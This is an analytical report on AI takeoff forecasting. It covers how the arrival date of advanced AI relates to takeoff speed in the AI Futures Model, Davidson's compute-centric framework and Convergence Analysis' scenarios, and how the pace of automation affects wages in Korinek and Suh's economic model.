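| 0.7 | 0.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.2 years | 26 years |

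With *b* at 0.7, even infinitely many doublings would take only about 3.3 years, so some other limit would have to stop the process.

The project calculates *b* for a simplified situation. AI already does all the research, the company gets no more chips, coding gets no better, and intelligence has no upper limit. Research taste is the only thing that improves. If *b* is below 1 even then, the project calls the result a taste-only singularity. The formula is:

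*b* = 2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time software efficiency doubles, the research effort needed to keep it growing at the same rate goes up by a factor of 2^*β*. Taste-only singularities happen when *m* is larger than *β*.

In the median case, *m* is 0.248 and *β* is 0.315. Software must then become about 16 times as efficient for research taste to double. By that time, ideas are harder to find, and maintaining the same growth rate takes about 2.4 times as much effort. Better taste has only doubled the effort, so the next doubling takes 2.4 ÷ 2, or about 1.2 times as long.

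The value of *m* depends on how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than the median researcher, and on how quickly AI moves up that scale. The project estimated that pace from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. This is reasonable without direct data, but research taste is harder to measure than most skills with a long record of scores, and AI could improve at it at a different rate.

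### Results for all arrival dates

The published results use the inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers. In his median case, *b* is 1.2, so there is no taste-only singularity. But the inputs are very uncertain, and in 38% of his simulations, *b* is below 1.

In 17% of the simulations, *b* is at least as low as in the model behind AI 2027, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. The scenario is a story with two possible endings, accompanied by separate numerical forecasts of timelines and takeoff, as the host of the podcast AXRP describes it in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In the takeoff forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The forecast used different inputs in different places, so *b* was 0.64 in one and 0.78 in another. The new model usually gives a higher *b*, mainly because the project now expects AI's research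 taste to improve more slowly.

The length of a simulation's takeoff depends on more than its *b*. The AI Futures Project gives a 38% chance that takeoff is at least as fast as the median in the AI 2027 forecast, more than twice the 17% share of simulations with such a low *b*. (This 38% is separate from the 38% of simulations with *b* below 1.) The AI 2027 forecast assumed that the company would get no more chips after the superhuman coder. In the new model, the company keeps getting more chips and better coding still helps a little, so takeoff is faster than in the old forecast for the same *b*.

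Growth in chips also prevents some of the slowest takeoffs. If *b* is above 1 and only taste improves, progress keeps slowing. New chips keep it going, so many simulations without a taste-only singularity still reach superintelligence within a few years. The new model therefore gives less weight than the old one to both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

### The simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027

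The project then kept only the simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. This milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder. A superhuman coder is as productive as a company whose coders are all as good as its best one, work 30 times as fast, and have 30 copies each. With every input at Lifland's median, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, so a 2027 arrival is unusually early.

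Of the simulations that remained, 35% had a *b* below that of the AI 2027 forecast, compared with 17% of all simulations. By Bayes' theorem, the same two numbers show how much more likely an aggressive simulation, meaning one with such a low *b*, is to reach the milestone in 2027:

P(2027 | aggressive) ÷ P(2027) = P(aggressive | 2027) ÷ P(aggressive) = 35% ÷ 17% ≈ 2.1

Aggressive simulations are therefore about twice as likely as the average simulation to produce a superhuman coder in 2027. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 simulations reach the milestone in 2027. The 100 is an invented figure, but the calculation doesn't require the overall chance of a 2027 arrival.

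| | Superhuman coder in 2027 | Any other outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 35 | 135 | 170 |
| Less aggressive | 65 | 765 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 aggressive simulations, 35 (about 21%) reach the milestone in 2027, compared with 10% of all simulations and about 8% of the less aggressive ones.

Among the simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 65% are still less aggressive ones. A forecaster who learned that it had arrived that year should worry much more about an explosive takeoff, but not treat it as the most likely outcome. Learning that it had not arrived in 2027 would change much less. In the example, the aggressive share would fall only from 17% to 15%, because the superhuman coder doesn't arrive in 2027 in most aggressive simulations either.

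These percentages give only the chance of a low *b* for one early arrival year. A full scenario grid would also need the distribution of takeoff lengths for that year, and both results for middle and late arrivals. Readers can't extrapolate the middle and late results from 2027, because the link between *b* and arrival date may be strong only among the earliest simulations.

### Why early arrival and low *b* go together

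The project gives two reasons for the link. One is that some inputs make AI's contribution to research more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. The rate at which ideas get harder to find is probably one such input. It is part of the formula for *b*, and it also affects how much progress the company gets from its research before that milestone. If ideas stay fairly easy to find, early AI help brings the milestone forward, and progress after it is faster too.

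The other reason is that the modellers correlated some of the inputs. A simulation that draws a high value for how quickly AI gets better at coding also tends to draw a high value for how quickly AI's research taste improves. Fast improvement at coding makes the milestone come early, and fast improvement in taste makes *b* low.

Such a correlation can link timelines to takeoff on its own. Suppose that AI gets better at coding quickly in 200 of 1,000 simulations and improves its taste quickly in 200, and that only those with fast coding reach the milestone early. If the model draws the two inputs independently, about 40 of the 200 early simulations (20%) will also have fast improvement in taste, the same share as in the whole set. If the modeller instead specifies that half of the simulations with fast coding also have fast improvement in taste, without changing how AI does research, the share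 among early arrivals is 50%.

The correlation seems plausible because coding and research taste could improve through the same advances in training. They might even be two ends of one spectrum from small tasks to large ones. But companies can check automatically whether a program works, while finding out whether a research direction was good can take months. Training methods that rely on quick feedback could therefore improve coding much faster than taste. Kokotajlo himself is not sure that shorter timelines go with faster takeoffs.

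The 17% and 35% figures can't show how much of the increase each reason explains, but rerunning the simulations without the correlations would. The overall share of aggressive simulations should stay at 17%, because *b* depends on taste and not on coding. The share among 2027 arrivals should fall, and any excess over 17% would come from the inputs that matter both before and after the milestone. Someone who thinks coding and taste improve independently should therefore expect the share among 2027 arrivals to be between 17% and 35%.

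What remained would still depend on judgement because, according to the project, only some of the model's inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The 35% is best read as what the modellers' beliefs about AI research imply about a 2027 arrival. This is useful because the implication is hard to work out without a simulation, but it is not additional evidence that the beliefs are correct.

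### A separate effect of the arrival date

Takeoff can also be slower after a late arrival because of chip supply, which *b* leaves out. In the model, the company's supply grows more slowly in later years, so new chips contribute less to a takeoff that starts later.

Changing one input at a time in the online version of the model shows this effect. If each doubling of the time horizon takes 90% as much progress as the last, getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence takes 2.7 years. Raising this to 99% delays the Automated Coder until January 2040, and the takeoff then lasts four years and two months. Leaving that input unchanged and lengthening the current doubling time to 9.5 months delays the Automated Coder almost as much, until December 2039, and the takeoff again lasts four years and two months.

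Neither change affects how quickly research taste improves, so the correlation between coding and taste doesn't contribute to the effect. Slower growth in chips is probably the main cause, though the delay may also lengthen the takeoff slightly in other ways, such as by changing how efficient AI is at coding when takeoff begins. The effect therefore depends on the forecast for chip supply, and most of it should disappear if chips kept growing at today's rate into the 2040s.

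### Lifland's adjustments

Lifland's final forecast puts more weight on fast takeoffs than the model does. He raises the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year from 26% to 30%, and in less than three years from 43% to 60%. Most of the added probability goes to takeoffs that last between one and three years, which rise from 17% to 30%. His overall median is about two years, while the median simulation takes about five.

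His main reason is that the model covers only software research. Very capable AI would also speed up chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. These respond more slowly than software, but Lifland thinks a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference. He expects them to matter most when there is no taste-only singularity, because takeoff then lasts long enough for new factories and better chips to help. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to choose research that needs fewer experiments, which would ease the shortage of chips.

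Lifland thinks mistakes in the model would on average make takeoff slower than predicted, but he finds the reasons to expect a faster takeoff stronger. He also lengthens his timelines, moving his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data.

The adjusted forecast combines a later start with a faster takeoff, although in the model itself later starts tend to go with slower takeoffs. The two are consistent because Lifland adjusts the start date and the takeoff speed for different omissions. But he gives his adjusted takeoff figures for all arrival dates together. They can't simply replace the numbers in an early or late row of a grid, since the omissions may matter more for some dates than for others. A takeoff in the 2040s, for example, might start with far more automated factories than one in 2027.

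Kokotajlo also moves probability from slower takeoffs to faster ones. He trusts the model less for takeoff than for timelines, and he thinks disputes about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than better estimates of the inputs.

### The 2026 versions

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. It also described the milestone more practically, as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

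In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs. They were dissatisfied with the time horizon because nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. One new method uses AI revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses the speed-up AI gives software engineers at AI companies. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, so that no effect counts as zero, and extrapolate how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, if AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder would be 0.5, and after three doublings engineers would be 5 times as fast.

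The AI Futures Project runs the methods separately and combines their results as a weighted mixture. If one method tends to predict earlier dates, it will supply a larger share of the early-arrival simulations. An early row would then differ from a late one partly because more of its simulations came from that method. A forecaster would have to sort each method's simulations separately to tell whether early arrival really goes with a low *b*.

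On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Some observers thought it went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, published on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

If 2027 is now a likely year for advanced AI, the December 2025 figure of 35% no longer applies as it stands. Suppose that half of all simulations reached a superhuman coder in 2027 and that 17% were still aggressive overall. Even if that half included every aggressive simulation, the aggressive share would be only 17 out of 50, or 34%. The true share would probably be much lower, because some aggressive simulations would arrive in other years. It could reach 35% again only if the new evidence also made aggressive simulations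 more common overall. An early arrival is weaker evidence about the takeoff when forecasters already expected it.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) raises a different doubt, about what a later arrival would mean. Its model uses eight inputs, compared with 33 in the *AI Futures Model* simulations. The median date at which AI does more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. In most of the simpler model's simulations, research output grows 300 to 3,000 times by 2035, and AI becomes a thousand to ten million times as efficient. The author therefore suspects that current trends will lead to extremely powerful AI on "medium" timelines even without the full automation of coding and the superhuman research taste that drive the AI Futures Model's faster forecasts.

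In METR's model, research output can grow enormously in the early 2030s even without superhuman research taste. A forecaster who fills in the middle row of a grid by sorting simulations from the AI Futures Model might miss this, and conclude from an arrival in those years that taste had improved slowly and that takeoff would be gradual. Sorting can only reveal links between the causes that a model includes, so a grid based on a single model may make takeoff in the middle and late rows look more gradual than it should.

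## Does an earlier arrival mean a faster takeoff?

An earlier arrival can mean a faster or a slower takeoff, depending on what brought the date forward. In Davidson's approximation, takeoff length is the effective FLOP gap divided by the growth rate of effective compute. A gap of four orders of magnitude therefore takes 4 years to cross if effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, and 10 years if it grows by 0.4. The arrival date also depends on how long it takes to reach the start of the gap. A change that shortens this earlier period can bring AGI forward without shortening the takeoff, and may even lengthen it.

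Suppose AGI requires eight orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's AI, and AI can do 20% of tasks after the first four. Effective compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year until that point, then by one a year because AI helps with the research. The table illustrates the main possibilities with this invented case and four changes to it, each of which makes AGI arrive earlier.

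| Change to the starting case | AI can do 20% of tasks | AGI arrives | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 years |
| AGI needs less compute (six orders away, with a gap of three) | Year 7.5 | Year 10.5 | 3 years |
| Growth is twice as fast throughout (0.8, then 2) | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 years |
| Growth is faster at first and slower later (0.8 throughout) | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 years |
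| The gap is wider (six orders) | Year 5 | Year 11 | 6 years |

The first two changes shorten the takeoff, and the last two lengthen it.

### When AGI needs less compute

A low training requirement makes AGI arrive earlier and also limits the size of the gap, which has to fit between existing AI and AGI. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives separate best guesses of the gap for low and high requirements. This table combines them with the largest training run at the time, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a constant growth rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, roughly what Davidson expects from human investment alone.

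| FLOP needed for AGI | Distance from the largest run | Best guess of the gap | Time until AGI | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 5.5 orders | 2 to 3 orders | 11 years | 4 to 6 years |
| 10^36 | 11.5 orders | 4 orders | 23 years | 8 years |
| 10^38 | 13.5 orders | 5 to 6 orders | 27 years | 10 to 12 years |

If AGI needs only 10^30 FLOP, Davidson moves the start of the gap lower, but that still leaves little room for a wide gap. If AGI needs 10^38 FLOP, he gives more weight to the evidence for a wide gap, because AGI would then probably require training on very long tasks, while training on short tasks would still produce AI of great economic value.

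A low requirement also leaves more room for spending to rise quickly. Davidson points out that if AGI is easy to develop, the largest training run will still use a small share of the world's chips when AI can perform 20% of tasks, so developers can raise that share during the takeoff. At his growth rates, a gap of three orders of magnitude takes about 4 years to cross if the share keeps rising (0.7 orders of magnitude a year), compared with 7.5 years if it has already reached its cap (0.4 a year).

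Davidson compared two sets of simulations with randomly drawn inputs to see how much the compute requirement matters when the other inputs are also uncertain. The median requirement was about 10^36 FLOP in one set and about 10^31 FLOP in the other. The takeoff lengths cover only simulations that reach AGI by 2100.

| Result | Median requirement of 10^36 | Median requirement of 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
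| Median date of full automation | 2043 | 2033 |
| Takeoff for economic tasks, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff for economic tasks, 10th to 90th percentile | 0.8 to 12.5 years | 0.5 to 6.1 years |
| Takeoff for research tasks, median | 4.3 years | 3.7 years |
| Takeoff for research tasks, 10th to 90th percentile | 1.6 to 14.6 years | 1.7 to 9.1 years |
| World output doubles over 4 years before it doubles within 1 | 74% | 49% |
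| World output doubles over 8 years before it doubles within 2 | 47% | 32% |

The last two rows come from the *Takeoff speeds report*, where Davidson uses them to answer Paul Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world almost as much. Davidson agrees that this makes a sudden jump unlikely, but the slightly worse AI could come a year earlier or only a second earlier. If AI went from its present level to AGI in a month, world output might go straight from doubling in 24 years to doubling in one year, even though AI progress was continuous.

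The lower requirement raises the share of simulations that fail Christiano's four-year test for a slow takeoff from 26% to 51%. An early arrival for this reason therefore makes a slow takeoff less likely but doesn't rule it out. The output figures are less reliable than the automation figures because the model leaves out delays in putting AI to use. Davidson thinks this omission makes the model's growth rates for world output too high.

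In the research figures, lowering the requirement cuts the 90th percentile from 14.6 years to 9.1 but leaves the 10th percentile almost unchanged. A limit on the gap would have this effect, because a short distance to AGI rules out a wide gap, while a long distance allows either a wide gap or a narrow one. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson finds it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years from the model unless AGI needs at least 10^38 FLOP. Very slow takeoffs therefore depend on a high requirement, which usually means AGI arrives late, but fast takeoffs can happen at almost any date.

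To enforce the limit, the simulations keep the training requirement and redraw the other inputs whenever a combination implies that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. In the main set, this lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

Davidson also specified that low requirements tend to go with narrow gaps and with fast growth in investment, since investment would start from a lower base. He thinks he made the correlations between inputs too strong, which makes extreme results too common. Sorting these simulations by arrival date would therefore probably show a stronger link between early arrival and fast takeoff than Davidson believes exists.

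### When inputs grow faster

Faster growth in chips, spending or algorithms shortens both the wait for AGI and the takeoff, as long as it lasts. Plausible growth rates vary widely. Bio Anchors implied growth of about 0.36 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.26 later. A gap of four orders of magnitude would take 11 years to cross at the first rate and 15 at the second. Davidson expects effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff, and considers a hundredfold possible. At those rates, the same gap would take 2 to 6 years.

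Some of this faster growth has already happened. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating the Full Takeoff Model with the new data moves its median from 2043 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. A forecaster who accepts the earlier dates for this reason should usually expect a shorter takeoff too, much as in the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027.

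But not all growth can continue. A company that trains a model on a hundred times as large a share of the world's chips increases its training compute by two orders of magnitude, and can't repeat that increase once it is using most of the chips that one training run can get. If the increase comes before AI can do 20% of tasks, AGI arrives earlier, but less of this fast growth is left for the takeoff. In the fourth row of the invented example, growth of 0.8 orders of magnitude a year throughout brings AGI forward by four years and makes the takeoff a year longer.

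A grid that labels a row "fast compute growth" therefore leaves out how long that growth lasts. Two forecasters could agree that compute will grow tenfold a year until 2030 and that AGI will arrive in 2033. If one expected the growth to continue after 2030 and the other expected it to stall, they would predict very different takeoffs.

### When the gap is wider

The size of the gap has the opposite effect. If the training requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but AGI earlier. Useful AI then needs less compute, so it arrives sooner and has longer to speed up the remaining research.

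In the invented example, narrowing the gap from four orders of magnitude to two shortens the takeoff from 4 years to 2. But people now have to cover the other two orders of magnitude without AI's help, which takes 5 years instead of 2, so AGI arrives in year 17 instead of year 14. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives the same tradeoff for the full model, in which shortening the takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three.

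The close match is partly a coincidence, but the example also has a feature in common with the full model. Growth in the example is 2.5 times as fast once AI helps, which is also Davidson's overall estimate of how much AI's help speeds up the crossing. If *k* is this speed-up, the trade-off is:

delay in AGI = (*k* − 1) × reduction in takeoff length

With *k* at 2.5, shortening the takeoff by one year delays AGI by a year and a half. If AI's help made growth only 1.5 times as fast, the delay would be half a year. If AI did not help at all, changing the gap would not affect the arrival date.

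*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* calls this relationship counter-intuitive and advises Davidson to mention it wherever he compares more and less aggressive scenarios. The relationship also makes a grid harder to fill in, because moving from the central column to one with a narrower gap changes the arrival date, so the new cell may belong in a different row. To keep AGI in year 14 with a gap of only two orders of magnitude, the forecaster in the invented example would have to place AGI 6.8 orders of magnitude away instead of eight, which lowers the training requirement by a factor of about 16.

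The size of the gap also affects the late rows. Davidson thinks that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2060, it probably has both a high training requirement and a narrow gap, though poor returns to research could also delay it. A high requirement allows a slow takeoff, but if the gap is wide, early AI would usually speed up progress enough for AGI to arrive before 2060. Among simulations with a high requirement, the latest arrivals should therefore tend to have narrower gaps, so their takeoffs may be shorter than the trend in the earlier rows would suggest.

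Two of the same reviewer's criticisms have opposite implications for takeoff speed. A sudden new technique would make takeoff both sooner and faster than the model predicts. A gap wider than Davidson's estimate would make takeoff slower, but it would also bring AGI forward if the AGI requirement were held fixed. Someone who found both criticisms persuasive would have two reasons to expect AGI earlier, but wouldn't know whether to expect a faster or slower takeoff.

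### Could a late arrival cause a faster takeoff?

A late arrival could make takeoff very fast if a compute overhang has built up by then. A compute overhang is a stock of computing hardware large enough for developers to scale up a newly found method immediately.

Suppose researchers find a new training method that lowers the requirement for AGI from 10^36 FLOP to 10^30, and the requirement for 20% of tasks to 10^28. If they find it when the largest affordable training run is 10^27 FLOP, and that limit grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, developers would need two and a half years to reach 20% of tasks and another five to reach AGI. If researchers found the same method later, when developers could already afford 10^31 FLOP, developers would not have to wait for more compute, and takeoff would last only as long as the training took.

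More chips would also mean more copies of the AI. Davidson estimates that if nobody can train AGI by about 2035, there will be enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI systems of the time. To illustrate how this could speed up research, the *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that about 20,000 skilled people currently take two years to double the efficiency of AI software. Ten million equally skilled AGIs would be 500 times as many researchers. If their work added up perfectly and they had enough chips for experiments, the first doubling would take about a day and a half.

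An early AGI might not speed up research much. Davidson notes that if AGI needs less than 10^28 FLOP to train, the world may not have enough computing power to run enough AGIs for a large speedup.

OpenAI's 2023 essay "Planning for AGI and beyond" considered the four combinations of short or long timelines with slow or fast takeoffs. It reported that many people at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest, partly because an early AGI would leave less of a compute overhang. The possibility of an overhang is also a reason to doubt, as Kokotajlo does, whether shorter timelines go with faster takeoffs.

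Whether a late arrival creates an overhang depends on the cause of the delay. If AGI is late because chips are scarce, there will be no large stock of them to use. If it is late because the training requirement is high, chips will be plentiful by the time it arrives, but AI will have improved along the way as developers scaled up existing methods. The overhang argument works best if AGI is late because an idea was missing. The Full Takeoff Model doesn't cover that case, since it assumes that AGI will come from improving and scaling up current methods.

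Developers might also use the spare chips before AGI arrives by letting weaker AI systems think for longer. According to *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the higher the training requirement, the more this would bring AGI forward. A large stock of chips would then make automation earlier and more gradual, leaving less of an overhang when AGI arrived.

The *Takeoff speeds report* makes a more general objection by considering AGIs that do software research on a fixed set of chips. Once they have doubled their total output, they work twice as fast, so a second doubling would take half as long if it needed the same amount of work. It will probably need more, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling takes more than half as long as the one before and the acceleration is fairly gradual. The main exception is when another input also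 grows quickly. If the AGIs had twice as many chips for each successive doubling, each could take as little as a quarter as long as the one before.

An overhang could supply those extra chips. But Davidson questions whether developers would wait until just after AGI to move chips into AI research. If the transition to AGI takes decades, they will probably have used AI to improve algorithms for years, and few easy gains will be left from moving more chips into research. He therefore thinks a sudden shift of chips would matter mainly if the transition to AGI had been rapid anyway.

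Davidson's analysis of economic growth leads to a similar view. For growth to jump suddenly, AI has to quickly become able to replace human labour, and there has to be enough computing power soon afterwards to replace that labour many times over. He finds that the second condition is nearly always met in his model, either because the chips needed to train AGI can run tens of billions of copies or because effective compute is growing so fast by then. Chips can switch from one use to another, so nobody has to manufacture special ones for AGI first. Whether growth jumps therefore usually depends on how quickly AI becomes able to replace human labour, and extra chips alone don't guarantee a fast transition.

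The overhang argument also seems to conflict with the AI Futures Model, in which a takeoff around 2040 is slower than one in the early 2030s. The argument relies on the number of chips, while the model's result reflects how quickly that number grows. By 2040 the world will probably have many more chips than it has now, but the model assumes the supply will be growing more slowly. A new method that works on existing hardware would benefit from the large stock, but slow growth will hold progress back if each further improvement needs more hardware than the last.

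Starting early may not prevent an overhang either. The reviewer of Davidson's report would not be surprised if artificial neural networks could match the brain with 1% as many connections, which is within an order of magnitude of the number in AI systems at the time. If so, the hardware for a sudden advance already existed, and only the method was missing. Early progress can also increase the supply of chips, because companies spend some of the money from useful AI products on more computing power. A company that hurries to use up today's spare chips may therefore cause manufacturers to build more.

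These objections don't eliminate the overhang, but they limit when it should change a forecast. Forecasters have good reason to raise the probability of a very fast takeoff if they expect AGI to arrive late because a crucial idea is missing, but much less reason if they expect the delay to come from high training requirements or slow chip production. If AGI arrives early, a shortage of chips might slow the takeoff a little, but Davidson expects that AI could still go from AGI to superintelligence within a year.

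### Seven routes to transformative AI by 2035

Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* describes seven ways that transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial or agricultural revolution did) could arrive by 2035. Five depend on larger training runs, feedback loops that improve AI, or both. In the other two, researchers find a new approach that leads to transformative AI fairly quickly without relying mainly on either.

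The report distinguishes two kinds of feedback. Direct feedback occurs when AI does the work of AI researchers and engineers, and each generation helps build a better one. Indirect feedback works through the rest of society, for example when investors put profits from AI into more chips, or when competition between countries leads governments to support AI development. The table lists the routes and, in the last column, the takeoff that each seems to imply, inferred from how progress happens on that route.

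| Route | How transformative AI arrives by 2035 | Implied takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | Larger training runs keep working, with quick fixes for problems such as a shortage of data | Gradual, at about the current pace |
| Rising Tide | Scaling runs into a serious obstacle, such as cost, but revenue from AI pays for more compute | Gradual, perhaps after a slowdown |
| New Spark | Scaling stalls, but AI does enough research to keep progress at its current rate | Gradual, from a starting point close to transformative AI |
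| New Engine | Scaling stalls, then AI research speeds progress up greatly | Fast, possibly after a period of little progress |
| Dual Engine | Scaling continues and AI research speeds it up | Fast, with no slowdown first |
| Two routes through a new approach | Developers adopt a different way of building AI | Possibly sudden, if existing chips are enough |

New Spark and New Engine differ mainly in how strong the direct feedback is, but they could look very different in the years before 2035. Suppose transformative AI arrives at the start of 2035 on both routes, and takeoff again covers the last four orders of magnitude of effective compute. On the New Spark route, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff begins in 2027 and lasts eight years. On the New Engine route, progress stalls four orders of magnitude short of transformative AI, then resumes at the start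 of 2033 at two orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts two years.

At the start of 2033, AI on the slower New Spark route would be one order of magnitude short of transformative AI, while AI on the faster New Engine route would be four orders short. Someone who judged the danger of a fast takeoff by how capable AI was at that time would wrongly conclude that the danger was greater on the New Spark route. A year after transformative AI arrived, AI on the New Engine route would be two orders of magnitude past that level if the acceleration continued, compared with half an order on the New Spark route. Convergence Analysis likewise expects the route to affect how far AI has advanced beyond the transformative level by 2035 and what warning signs appear along the way.

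Direct feedback, in which AI improves AI, can lead to an early arrival without a fast takeoff. Whether it does depends on how soon the feedback starts, how much and how quickly each round improves AI, how long the improvements continue and how far AI still has to go. Sceptics argue that improvements will get harder to find and that other bottlenecks will slow each round. The report accepts that these objections cast doubt on exponential or faster growth, but argues that feedback wouldn't need to accelerate for long to produce transformative AI by 2035. If AI were already close, a few modest improvements could be enough. The case for an early arrival is therefore stronger than the case for an explosive takeoff, though both rely on this feedback.

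The report also argues that having several plausible routes should raise the probability of an early arrival. This is reasonable up to a point, but the routes are not independent. New Spark, New Engine and Dual Engine all require AI to automate a large part of AI research within the decade. If that proved much harder than expected, all three would become less likely. Straight Path and Dual Engine both depend on scaling continuing without a serious obstacle.

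Convergence Analysis doesn't single out any route as especially likely, so its scenarios don't give a single takeoff length for arrival by 2035. Calculating one would require a probability for each route. In the example above, a forecaster who considered New Spark and New Engine equally likely would get an average takeoff of five years, although neither route has a five-year takeoff.

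## How do timeline assumptions change economic forecasts?

If advanced AI arrives earlier, the growth and job losses that economists expect from it also come earlier. There is also less time to build machines and data centres, reorganise firms and move workers into new jobs. In some economic models, wages fall instead of rising because there is too little time for these changes. In surveys, however, economists disagree much more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about when it will arrive.

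### Tasks, capital and wages

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide human work into small tasks and rank them by complexity. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. They suggest measuring a task's complexity by how much computation a machine needs to do it. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially, much as computing power has. AGI here means AI that can do every task people can, so it arrives when the level passes the most complex human task.

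Either people or capital (machines, buildings and computers) can do the tasks below the level, but only people can do the rest. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for another. Labour is scarcer than capital, and earns more, as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, workers keep this advantage until machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%. With equal amounts, they lose it at 50%. Beyond that point some people do the same work as machines, and a unit of labour earns only what a unit of capital earns.

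Wages start to fall before then. Automating a task pushes wages up by raising output, but also pushes them down by crowding workers into fewer remaining tasks. The second effect eventually outweighs the first unless capital grows fast enough. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with machines doing 61% of tasks and 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour. Applying their wage formula to those values gives the following wages, with the starting wage set to 100.

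| Share of tasks machines can do | Capital unchanged | Capital doubled | Capital quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 | 181 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 | 236 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 | 255 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 | 122 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Wages fall by more than half if automation goes from 61% to 80% before anyone adds capital, but rise by 19% if capital doubles in the meantime. At 100% automation, more capital makes no difference to wages, because a machine can replace any worker.

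### Full automation in 20 years or in five

Korinek and Suh take their two arrival dates from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. They simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and never finish | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
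| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of human tasks remains | Collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

They bring AGI forward by assuming that the hardest human tasks are less complex, which resembles lowering the training requirement in Davidson's model. In both AGI scenarios the economy ends up growing by 18% a year, and wages end up at the same low level. The long-run growth rate depends on the productivity of capital (0.50), its yearly depreciation (0.10), people's impatience to consume (0.04) and their preference for steady consumption (2):

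(0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.18

None of these inputs depends on when AGI arrives, so in this model an earlier arrival makes fast growth start sooner without making it any faster.

The timeline matters more for wages during the transition. Machines take over about 2 percentage points of tasks each year in the 20-year scenario and about 8 in the five-year one. If nobody added capital, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of tasks, which would take about 11 years in the slower scenario and less than 3 in the faster one. In the 20-year simulation, investment delays the rapid fall in labour's share of income until about year 14. In the five-year simulation, investment barely delays the collapse in wages, which still comes after about three years.

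A forecast that assumes AI arrives early also has to include what AI will still be unable to do, or what people will choose not to hand over to it. In the bout of automation scenario, AI might take over most office work within a few years and still leave many tasks to people, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages would then collapse almost as they do in the aggressive scenario, but they could recover once capital caught up with automation.

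These scenarios illustrate what different assumptions imply, and the two economists don't assign them probabilities. In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) gave each of three earlier scenarios, including AGI in 20 years and AGI in five years, more than a 10% chance.

### How fast is too fast for wages?

When some human tasks always remain, wages in the long run depend on how quickly machines take over the remaining ones. Let *a* be the share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year. With the published inputs, Korinek and Suh's result is:

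| Pace of automation | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| *a* up to 9% a year | 2 × *a* |
| *a* between 9% and 18% a year | 2 × (18% − *a*) |
| *a* above 18% a year | None, after a collapse |

Under business as usual, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and wages grow by 2% a year. Faster automation helps workers up to a rate of 9%, at which the number of human tasks halves about every eight years. Above 18%, when it halves in less than four years, wages collapse even though people never run out of work that only they can do. The 18% limit is the long-run growth rate of capital. If capital could grow by only 5% a year, wages would collapse at any automation rate above 5%.

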